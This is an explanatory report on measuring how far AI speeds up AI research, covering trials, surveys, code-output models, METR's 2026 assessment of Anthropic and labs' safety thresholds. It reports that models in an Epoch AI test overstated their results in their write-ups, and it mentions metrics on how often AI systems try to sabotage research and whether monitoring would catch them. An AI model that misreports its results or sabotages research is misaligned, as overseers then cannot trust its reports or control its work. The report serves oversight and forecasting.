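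They then applied the formula to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, models would reach a 50 per cent time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80 per cent horizon of one month seven years later than the old trend suggests. More distant milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

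The first of these dates already looks too late. Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, had a time horizon of 12 hours. To reach a working month of 167 hours, models would need 3.8 more doublings, which would take about 15 months at the recent pace of one doubling every four months. That is before compute growth is due to slow.

The forecast also assumes that AI labour cannot make up for a shortage of chips. Whitfill and colleagues state that their model rules out an acceleration driven by software alone, and that the model would no longer apply if one began. If OpenAI's compute growth slows in 2028 but the time horizon keeps growing as fast as before for several years, the assumption was probably wrong.

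## Measuring how much AI contributes to AI research

Comparing progress with inputs can show that something uncounted is helping research, but not whether it is AI. Researchers therefore also try to measure AI's contribution directly by timing people who use AI, surveying them, counting what they produce and testing AI systems on research problems. The results range from a slowdown to a thirteenfold gain, partly because the methods measure different things.

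### From faster tasks to faster progress

Task speed is how much sooner someone finishes a given task with AI. Uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's whole output. The overall speed of progress is how fast models become more capable. The gain from AI is usually smaller on each measure than on the one before, because each adds something that AI doesn't speed up.

Suppose AI makes coding ten times as fast. A project that used to take five hours of coding and five hours of reading, planning and discussion now takes 5.5 hours, so the uplift is 1.8. If labour and experimental compute each have a weight of one half in research effort, algorithmic efficiency grows 1.8^0.5 = 1.35 times as fast. Faster research doesn't make training compute grow any faster. If algorithmic efficiency used to triple every year while training compute grew fivefold, the whole chain looks like this:

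| Quantity | Speed compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Coding | 10× |
| Researchers' output | 1.8× |
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | 1.35× |
| Growth of effective compute | 1.14× |

The gap between task speed and uplift widens if people spend the saved time on less important work. METR (2026) gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive data dashboard that would have taken much longer without it but matters little to the project. Uplift can also exceed task speed if AI enables valuable work that nobody would otherwise have attempted.

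How much AI labour speeds up research depends partly on how short a lab is of computing power. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said that the time experiments take to run would be the main obstacle to faster progress if AI labour were abundant. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute.

### What companies could track

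*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. Ten relate to feedback, and the other four mainly concern oversight, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage research and whether monitoring would catch them.

| Metric | Possible evidence of feedback | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores on research tests | Models gain the ability to do research | Tests leave out long, ambiguous projects |
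| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | AI alone matches or beats mixed teams | Results depend on the people and tasks chosen |
| Compute efficiency | Efficiency gains get larger and stay larger | The cause may be scale or better data |
| Staff surveys | Reported uplift rises with each model | People misjudge their own productivity |
| AI's role in major decisions | AI helps to set research direction | AI may be involved without improving decisions |
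| Researchers' use of time | Time shifts from research tasks to directing AI | Company priorities also change how people spend time |
| Number of researchers and their performance | Fewer people do the same research | Hiring also follows funding and the job market |
| Distribution of compute | Research inference takes a larger share | Labs classify their computing differently |
| Capital's share of R&D spending | Spending shifts from staff to computing | Chip prices and training runs also affect it |
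| AI permissions | AI may take major actions without approval | Written rules may differ from practice |

Capital's share is the easiest to calculate, because companies already keep the accounts:

capital share = R&D spending on computing / total R&D spending × 100

A lab that spends $40 million on staff and $60 million on computing has a capital share of 60 per cent. If it spends another $60 million running research agents, the share rises to 75 per cent. The share would rise just as much if the money went to a larger training run, or if the price of chips doubled and the lab bought the same number. Chan and colleagues suggest combining this metric with the distribution of compute, which would distinguish spending on agents from spending on training.

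Even together, the two metrics could miss the feedback that matters most for self-sustaining acceleration. If a lab replaced its agents with better ones and ran them on the same chips, neither its spending nor its distribution of compute would change. The 100-fold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal coding shows that the company used far more AI labour, but not how much research that labour produced.

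Chan and colleagues propose measuring how researchers spend their time by using AI software to classify the activity on their screens. The software would separate ordinary research, such as writing code or designing experiments, from directing AI systems and checking their work. A large shift toward directing and checking AI would be strong evidence that AI had taken over research tasks. It wouldn't show how much faster the research was going, since researchers who spend more time checking AI's work may get more or less done than before.

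A lab may even hire more researchers as AI does more of the work, because while AI still needs people for some tasks, it can make each of them more valuable. Chan and colleagues also warn that a single task that only people can do may hold back a largely automated lab. Automating that last task could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing any of the metrics.

### Trials with and without AI

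The best-known trial of AI's effect on programmers found that it slowed them down. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers list tasks from their own projects, then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), but the developers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster. The slowdown applies to older tools, but the developers' misjudgement is still a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much AI speeds up their work.

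METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The original developers now took 18 per cent less time with AI, with a range from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new developers took 4 per cent less, with a range from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. If a developer submits only tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will find no effect, even if AI would halve the time for the other half of the developer's tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to give up AI. Developers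 who ran several agents at once had trouble reporting how long each task had taken.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem by giving everyone AI and varying the model. In this pilot, participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. With Fable 5, they took about 4.4 hours to match the results of eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This comparison is relevant to feedback because feedback can strengthen only if newer models help researchers more than older ones did. However, AI may improve faster at tasks with easily measured results, such as a program's running time, than at the rest of research.

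### Asking researchers

Surveys are cheaper than trials and can cover a researcher's whole job. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. In one version, METR asked respondents how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them.

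The respondents' median estimate of their gains rose from 1.3 times for March 2025 to 2 times for March 2026, and their median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times. Taken at face value, these estimates suggest that uplift is growing as models improve.

There are good reasons to discount the figures. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect published work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

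Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied mainly on 16 employees' answers to a survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the survey provided little evidence for this. The lowest available answer, "unlikely", covered any chance below 50 per cent, so it did not distinguish an estimate of 1 per cent from one of 45 per cent. The survey's title and introduction also told employees that it would help rule out a dangerous level of capability, which may have encouraged reassuring answers.

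Five employees initially chose a higher probability. Anthropic contacted them and reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR objected that following up only with people who gave worrying answers could bias the result. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and according to METR, Anthropic's original report counted the missing answer as a no. METR still agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but based that judgement largely on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

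Even a better survey would have left out much of what matters for acceleration. METR notes that AI could do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the research direction. Such a system could greatly speed up progress without replacing every researcher.

In later surveys at Anthropic, employees reported rapidly growing productivity gains. The median employee reported a fourfold gain in March 2026, and Cotra cites informal reports of about twelvefold gains from the company's internal models that autumn. Both figures rely on self-assessment, which proved inaccurate in the 2025 trial. METR recommends asking managers as well, since they may judge more accurately how much useful work their teams produce.

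### Counting what researchers produce

Researchers can use records of finished work to estimate how much time AI saves, instead of relying on people's beliefs about their own speed. METR (2026) used transcripts of coding sessions from January 2026 to estimate how long seven of its technical staff would have needed without AI. On the tasks where they used AI, it made them an estimated 1.5 to 13 times faster, depending on the person. METR calls this a soft upper bound on uplift because people would not have done some of those tasks without AI.

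Epoch AI applied a similar method to 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's public coding tool. Language models estimated how long each contribution would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of work, by these estimates, on 8 per cent of their working days, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. If the estimates are right, nobody could have done that much in a day without AI, but long or complex code isn't always valuable.

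Anthropic has reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into the company's codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The ratio was 2.5 in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 in the first quarter of 2026.

### From eight times the code to researcher uplift

Thomas Kwa, who led METR's original time-horizon study, used economic models to convert the eightfold increase into an estimate of uplift. He presents the estimate as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it. The simplest model rests on five assumptions.

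| Assumption | Effect on uplift if it is wrong |
|---|---|
| A line of new code is worth as much as a line of old code | Lower if new code is wordier or less useful |
| Researchers spent half their time coding before AI | Lower if they spent less |
| AI speeds up only coding | Higher if it helps with other work |
| Researchers divide their time in the way that is best for research | Lower if they write code because it is fun |
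| A 1 per cent increase in code always adds 0.5 per cent to research output | Little change |

If β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI, these assumptions give

uplift = (increase in code)^β = 8^0.5 = 2.83

The result is higher than in the earlier example, where coding became ten times as fast but output rose only 1.8-fold. That example assumed every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Kwa points out that this can't be true at Anthropic. If other work took half of researchers' time and AI didn't speed it up, code output could at most have doubled under fixed proportions.

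Other assumptions about how easily code can replace other work barely affect the estimated uplift. If more code is of limited use without more planning and analysis, researchers move time away from coding, so AI must have made coding more than eight times as fast to produce the observed increase. In one such case, coding is 23 times as fast and takes only 17 per cent of researchers' time, leaving much more for other work, and uplift is 2.75. If code replaces other work easily, researchers spend more of their time coding. In one case they spend 83 per cent of it that way, coding needs to be only 4.8 times as fast, and uplift is 2.91.

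The share of time spent on coding matters far more. Kwa uses one half because it is about the median of what people told him was reasonable, but he says it is quite uncertain. The table shows results for different shares and adds a correction for wordier code. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. With Kwa's rough central figure of 1.83, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold.

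| Time spent coding before AI | Uplift with 8× the code | Uplift with 4.4× the code |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 70% | 4.3 | 2.8 |

Even without the correction, uplift is below two if coding used to take less than a third of researchers' time. Collecting data on how researchers spend their time, as Chan and colleagues propose, would therefore remove much of the uncertainty.

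Kwa also considers a version in which AI helps less with important code than with routine code. This gives an uplift of 2.33 to 2.66 with 8 times the code and 1.84 to 2.08 with 4.4 times the code. If AI made the rest of researchers' work 1.3 times as fast, the simple estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. His overall estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone.

Kwa converts uplift into research speed using a formula from Ryan Greenblatt that weights labour at 0.55 and compute at 0.45. With unchanged compute, an uplift of 2.83 speeds up research by a factor of 2.83^0.55 = 1.77. Doubling the speed would require an uplift of about 3.5. This helps explain how Anthropic could say in April 2026 that AI had fallen well short of doubling its pace of progress while its staff reported much larger gains.

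The effect on capability would be even smaller if training compute contributes separately. With the growth rates from the first example, research that is 1.77 times as fast would make effective compute grow only 1.3 times as fast.

### Research by AI alone

Uplift depends partly on how much AI can do without a person, which varies greatly with the type of research. Agents do well when a program can score every attempt. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs by 18 models on the optimizer contest in which Fable 5 closed most of the gap to the target. Each run used eight powerful chips for up to eight days, so the models could learn from many experiments. METR (2026) found in September that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

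Inventing a method is harder than improving a score. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Each could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the method, so their results are weaker evidence of invention. The test also covered only one method, so it can't show how often AI would find other, equally useful ones.

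AI could help researchers choose which ideas to test. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. Better choices could ease the shortage of computing power. Suppose a lab has enough computing power for 100 experiments and must choose between a good idea and a bad one for each. If AI helps it choose correctly 60 per cent of the time instead of 50, the lab tests 60 good ideas instead of 50. But comparing two existing ideas is only a small part of directing research, which also includes coming up with ideas and deciding when to abandon them.

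Automatically scored tests can also exaggerate how useful AI's work is. METR's *Notes* reports that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI agents' code changes that passed a coding benchmark's automatic tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee. AI work that needs correction can still raise researchers' output if checking and fixing it takes less time than starting from scratch.

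### Whether discoveries have accelerated

If AI makes researchers much more productive, discoveries should eventually come faster. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) used public records from computer security, mathematics and algorithm design to check whether the pace of discovery changed around January 2026.

The clearest change was in security. The maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed 39 vulnerabilities between January and early August 2026, compared with 6 in all of 2025. AI found at least 18 of the 39. Microsoft disclosed vulnerabilities at about 2.5 times its 2025 rate, although it credited AI with few of them. The number of vulnerabilities that attackers were known to have exploited grew much more slowly. Many of the new discoveries may therefore be less important, although attackers can also exploit a vulnerability months or years after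 its discovery.

METR found that progress in mathematics had probably accelerated, but the acceleration was hard to measure. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to the main preprint server nearly doubled between January and July, from 377 to 743, but more papers don't necessarily mean more important discoveries. Long-standing lists of open problems provide a stricter test, and AI helped solve three problems from them in 2026. METR's note probably understates the acceleration because it was written before the work described in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), which settled a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

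The records closest to AI research showed no clear acceleration. METR examined seven measures of algorithmic progress, including the NanoGPT speedrun, a similar contest in image recognition, commercial optimisation software and the chess program Stockfish. AI had contributed to records in the two training contests, but progress on none of the seven measures had sped up as much as progress in security or mathematics. Stockfish kept improving by about 50 rating points a year, and only one change to its code was credited to a language model.

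METR finds this puzzling because AI systems had improved the best known results on several optimisation problems at very little cost. People may have spent much more using AI to find vulnerabilities than to improve these algorithms. AI companies may also keep their best discoveries secret. Anthropic deliberately made the public version of Fable 5 less useful for developing frontier language models, so outside contests may not show what the company's own researchers can do. The public record is evidence against a general acceleration in algorithm design up to August 2026, but it doesn't rule out one inside the labs.

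### Working backward from a doubling

Cotra works backward from METR's estimate that Anthropic's capability progress had roughly doubled in speed, and asks how much uplift AI would have had to provide to cause the speedup.

The first step separates better algorithms from training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. If they used to account for a share s of the growth in effective compute, measured in logarithms, the required increase is

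speed-up in algorithmic progress = 1 + 1/s

A share of two thirds gives 2.5 and a share of one half gives 3, which matches Cotra's initial range of 2.5 to 3. She widens it to 2 to 3 because the overall speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

The next step assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally for finding better algorithms, and that AI adds only labour. Research effort then rises with the square root of labour, so making algorithmic progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. This result depends heavily on the weight given to labour.

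| Weight of labour | Uplift for 2× faster algorithmic progress | Uplift for 3× faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 8 | 27 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 9 |
| 2/3 | 2.8 | 5.2 |

The final step accounts for research getting harder as it advances, so an uplift that doubles the pace at first won't keep it doubled. Suppose algorithmic efficiency used to triple every year, with a return to research of 1 and no duplication of effort. If labour and compute have equal weights and experimental compute keeps growing at its old rate, sustaining twice the old pace requires an uplift of 4 at the start, about 7 after three months, 12 after six months and 36 after a year. Cotra's estimate is about 10 after several months of faster progress, though she calls it very uncertain.

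Cotra explains that a tenfold uplift is more like giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes in the outside world than giving each one a team of ten, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. She notes that the figure is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report, but their reports are too unreliable to confirm it.

Kwa's estimate of about 2.5 is much lower, but it isn't directly comparable with Cotra's. It covers only help with coding in the second quarter of 2026, while Cotra's covers all of a researcher's work in the autumn. In Kwa's simplest model, a tenfold uplift from coding alone would require 100 times as much code. If code output had doubled again by the autumn, to 16 times its old level, a tenfold uplift would also have required the rest of researchers' work to become about six times as productive.

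AI may have begun to help that much with planning, analysis and other work, but the tests of invention and judgement give little reason to assume so. Labour may instead matter more than Cotra assumes, or AI may have caused less of the acceleration. The overall speed-up may also be smaller than twofold, since the bottom of METR's range is only 1.3 times the earlier pace. With that speed-up, if algorithms used to account for half of the growth in effective compute, Cotra's first two steps give an initial uplift of about 2.6, almost the same as Kwa's estimate.

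## The 2026 assessment of acceleration at Anthropic

Cotra works backward from the doubling estimated by METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026. They examined whether the company's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration AI had caused. On 5 November, METR reported that progress was about twice as fast and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. This is the fullest attempt so far to measure acceleration and find its cause, but outsiders can check only part of it.

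### What METR could see

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Some of the scores came from unreleased models, though METR did not ask to try them, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

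METR also learned when each model became available to most Anthropic employees. Release dates can misrepresent how fast models improve. Suppose one model reaches staff in January and customers in April, and a better one reaches staff in April and customers in May. The release dates are one month apart, but the improvement took three months.

METR alone controlled the methods and conclusions. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. The check could have helped explain the acceleration, since moving chips from safety research to capability research can speed up progress without any help from AI.

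The timing gave Anthropic mixed incentives. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down while METR was at work. Evidence of rapid progress might impress investors, but it would also bring Anthropic closer to a threshold in its own safety policy.

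Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers go faster. METR could still share its main conclusions and indicate where they depended on redacted material. According to Bot Mutiny, the material METR could not describe included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Without the estimates of algorithmic progress, outsiders can't compare Anthropic's efficiency gains with its research effort, so they can't calculate its return to research.

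Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the matter, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Brinsa, McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

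### How METR arrived at a factor of two

METR compared AECI's growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025. AECI is Anthropic's internal capability index. METR also based its overall judgement on the redacted evidence.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8×) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1–2.9× |
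| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2×, with 1.3× or 3× unsurprising |

At 1.9 times the earlier pace, Anthropic made nearly two years of progress in one. The 95 per cent interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale, which matter more. Brinsa explains that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR assumes task difficulty is distributed, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. This is the problem of arbitrary units again, since the same test results imply almost no acceleration at the bottom of the range.

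METR has two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are, in which case the wider comparison may understate its progress. The public data do not show which is right.

The judgement that progress has roughly doubled therefore depends heavily on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. Most but not all of the METR team accepted it. The judgement also applies only to well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's benchmarks for these are increasingly saturated.

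Mowshowitz notes that METR's staff did not anticipate a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula Kwa used to convert uplift into research speed, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. This is a modest reason to trust METR's judgement, because the staff were not simply confirming a prior belief, but it does not reduce the uncertainty in the scale.

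### Compute, hiring and AI as causes

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, because it had figures for the compute used in each part of training, including pretraining and reinforcement learning. Rough arithmetic shows why this cause is easier to exclude than the others. Suppose training compute used to grow fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute grew 15-fold. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling the pace of capability gains requires effective compute to grow 15² = 225-fold a year. If algorithmic efficiency still grew threefold, training compute would have to grow 75-fold. Growth that large would be obvious to anyone with access to the company's records, and Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing only about fourfold a year.

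Ruling out faster growth in training compute still leaves possible causes other than AI. Anthropic might have hired faster, moved more of its computing power into experiments, or found a better training method without help from AI. METR thinks such factors probably played a large role in late 2025.

One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. dprkay, who examined the published data, counts two of the eleven researchers METR quotes as mentioning hiring, and guesses that the number of capability researchers grows 1.5- to 2-fold a year. Hiring at that rate is unlikely to explain the whole speed-up because, on Cotra's assumptions, doubling the pace of progress takes at least four times as much labour, on top of the growth that sustained the old pace.

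AI plausibly contributes by making ideas faster to test. Another researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas with AI's help. AI is still assisting human researchers in this work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although staff described "signs of life".

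METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, which is different from doing 80 per cent of the research. If progress is twice as fast as before, AI alone would make it 1.8 times as fast if the contributions to the speed-up add, or 2^0.8 = 1.74 times as fast if they multiply. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts the speed-up from AI at 1.7. With the same 80 per cent share, AI's factor is about 1.2 if overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast, and between 2.4 and 2.6 if it is three times as fast.

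The attribution to AI is the weakest part of the public case. The 80 per cent figure is a subjective estimate, and Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. At least one researcher favored a cause other than AI, but the public can't tell which, because the statement dprkay quotes from METR's report reads "My favored interpretation: [redacted non-AI factor]".

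The staff's estimate of a twelvefold gain in their own productivity adds little support. It comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji reactions, and METR treats it as very loose evidence.

### A single jump or a steeper trend

The main alternative to a lasting acceleration is a single jump in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an unusually strong and probably much larger model. The data available that spring were not enough to tell which had happened.

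Anthropic fitted two straight lines to its AECI scores and varied the date at which the slope changed. With the change at Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the change at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3. The second result depends almost entirely on the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so it reflects one exceptional model more than a trend.

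Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, seemed to support the idea of a jump. Anthropic calculated that Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the old trend of 13.6 points a year, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. The Opus series had apparently kept improving at its old pace while a larger model moved ahead. But work on Opus 4.7 must have been nearly finished when Mythos Preview appeared, so Opus 4.7's score could not show whether Mythos would speed up later research.

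Only results from later models could distinguish between the explanations. Suppose a company's index used to rise by 15 points a year. The table shows how many points it would gain after October 2025 under three explanations, two of which include a 6-point jump in April 2026.

| Explanation | By April 2026 | By October 2026 | By April 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace with one jump | 13.5 | 21.0 | 28.5 |
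| 1.9 times the old pace from October 2025 | 14.3 | 28.5 | 42.8 |
| One jump, then 1.63 times the old pace | 13.5 | 25.7 | 38.0 |

In April 2026, the three explanations differ by less than a point. By October, a company that had made only a jump would be 7.5 points behind one that had kept up the faster pace.

METR's unreleased models provided these later data. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models can argue that there was a jump but no change in the pace of progress. But the internal models kept improving too quickly for that explanation. Adding the most recent ones raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published with a Claude Haiku model, to about 1.9.

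The unreleased models are evidence against a jump alone, but not against a jump followed by a smaller acceleration. dprkay redrew METR's graph with an AI model's help and fitted this combination, leaving out the smaller Sonnet models. The slope after Mythos Preview was 1.63 times the earlier slope, and the line fit the data quite well. In the table, this explanation and steady growth at 1.9 times the old pace differ by less than three points in October 2026. That is small for this index, since dprkay found gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points between models that are probably versions of the same base model.

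If Mythos Preview caused the later acceleration by helping researchers, its effect should also have taken time to appear, because people must learn to use a new model and then train the next one. dprkay therefore tried a version in which the slope changes ten weeks after an early form of Mythos Preview became available. This raised the later slope only slightly, to 1.69 times the earlier one. Pretraining improvements may take longer, perhaps three to six months by dprkay's guess.

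The acceleration also persists without the Mythos models. In dprkay's fit, the remaining models, mostly from the Opus series, recently improved by 34.8 points a year, faster than the Mythos series' 27 to 29. If the gap between the two series was 4.8 points in April, as Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview imply, the smaller models would catch up within seven to ten months at these rates. They can't keep gaining on the larger models indefinitely, so some of their progress is probably catch-up, perhaps from training on the larger models' outputs.

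dprkay concludes that METR is probably right about a current pace of roughly twice the old one, but that Anthropic reached it only recently, after progressing at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026. This reading makes the past acceleration smaller but is no more reassuring about the future, because it means that progress was still speeding up in the autumn. dprkay also warns that the whole pattern could be noise, given the large error bars.

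### An acceleration that OpenAI had first

A lasting change of slope can also have a cause other than AI's help with research. nostalgebraist found that progress in OpenAI's models accelerated in 2024 and in Anthropic's in late 2025, and asks whether both accelerations have the same explanation. OpenAI's coincided with large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, when coding agents were still too weak to help much. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

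This account explains METR's finding that non-AI factors mattered in late 2025. It could also explain why METR's figure for all developers is lower, at 1.4, since OpenAI's earlier acceleration would make the industry's earlier trend steeper. For example, if Anthropic's index had been rising by 15 points a year and the industry's by 20, a new pace of 28.5 would be 1.9 times Anthropic's earlier rate but only 1.4 times the industry's. METR lists an unusually slow earlier period at Anthropic as a reason the true acceleration might be smaller.

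The length of the acceleration also doesn't count against nostalgebraist's explanation, because OpenAI's faster trend lasted too. Figures showing whether Anthropic expanded reinforcement learning from a low base in late 2025 would be better evidence. Such an expansion would not have required total training compute to grow faster. METR saw compute figures for each part of training and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, which is a reason to doubt that reinforcement learning explains all of it. But METR could not publish its reasoning, so readers can't check its judgement the way they can check nostalgebraist's explanation.

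### Thresholds for accelerated research

The difference between 1.5 and 2 matters for policy because Anthropic has set a safety threshold at 2. According to Cotra's summary of the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold for dramatic acceleration if it observes or expects capability progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and if AI's automation of that research is a plausible cause. Anthropic can therefore meet the threshold with a forecast, and without proof that AI caused the acceleration.

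Anthropic's public position changed quickly during 2026.

| Date | Statement or finding |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic: AI is well short of doubling the pace of progress |
| August | Anthropic: AI makes research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Early November | Anthropic: it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR: Anthropic may already have crossed it by mid-July |

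The August statement comes from a risk report covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the report, Anthropic also disclosed an unreleased model, Model 2, which it did not plan to ship.

METR also read a private version of the risk report, in which Anthropic expressed more doubt. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and that the company considered this more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that describing the result as roughly two would have been more informative than describing it as less than two.

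METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

Nobody can measure acceleration precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. On an index that used to rise by 15 points a year, the difference is less than half a point after a year, much smaller than the gap between two versions of the same model. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 extends well below and above the threshold. The comparison period adds doubt because coding agents were already in use before October 2025. If they had begun to speed up research by then, METR's baseline is too fast for Anthropic's definition and the true ratio is higher.

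Estimating acceleration from uplift would be no more precise. Anthropic calculated in April that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of about 40, four times Cotra's estimate. If the pace rises as a fixed power of uplift, Anthropic's figure implies that a twelvefold uplift would make progress only 1.6 times as fast. On Cotra's assumptions, the same uplift would be enough to cross the threshold.

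Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's central estimates support that view, since they roughly meet the first condition and comfortably meet the second. The figure for all developers and dprkay's refits are below two, but a company that wants advance warning has little reason to wait until every estimate agrees.

OpenAI's strictest threshold is much higher than Anthropic's. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model can reach the "critical" level for self-improvement in two ways. It can be a superhuman research scientist, or it can allow the company to make a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and to sustain that pace for several months. The "high" level below it applies when a model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. A company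 that had doubled its rate of progress would meet the first half of Anthropic's threshold but would be far from the fivefold pace in OpenAI's.

### Extrapolating from one doubling

Cotra's main concern is that the acceleration might compound. If the uplift is already about tenfold, better models should increase it, which would produce still better models sooner. Cotra writes that if this happens, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

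A simplified version shows how a doubling can lead to such a short forecast. Suppose progress is now twice as fast as it used to be, and the pace doubles again each time Anthropic makes what used to be a year's progress. The first such step takes 6 months, the next 3, and the one after that 1.5, so infinitely many steps would fit into 12 months.

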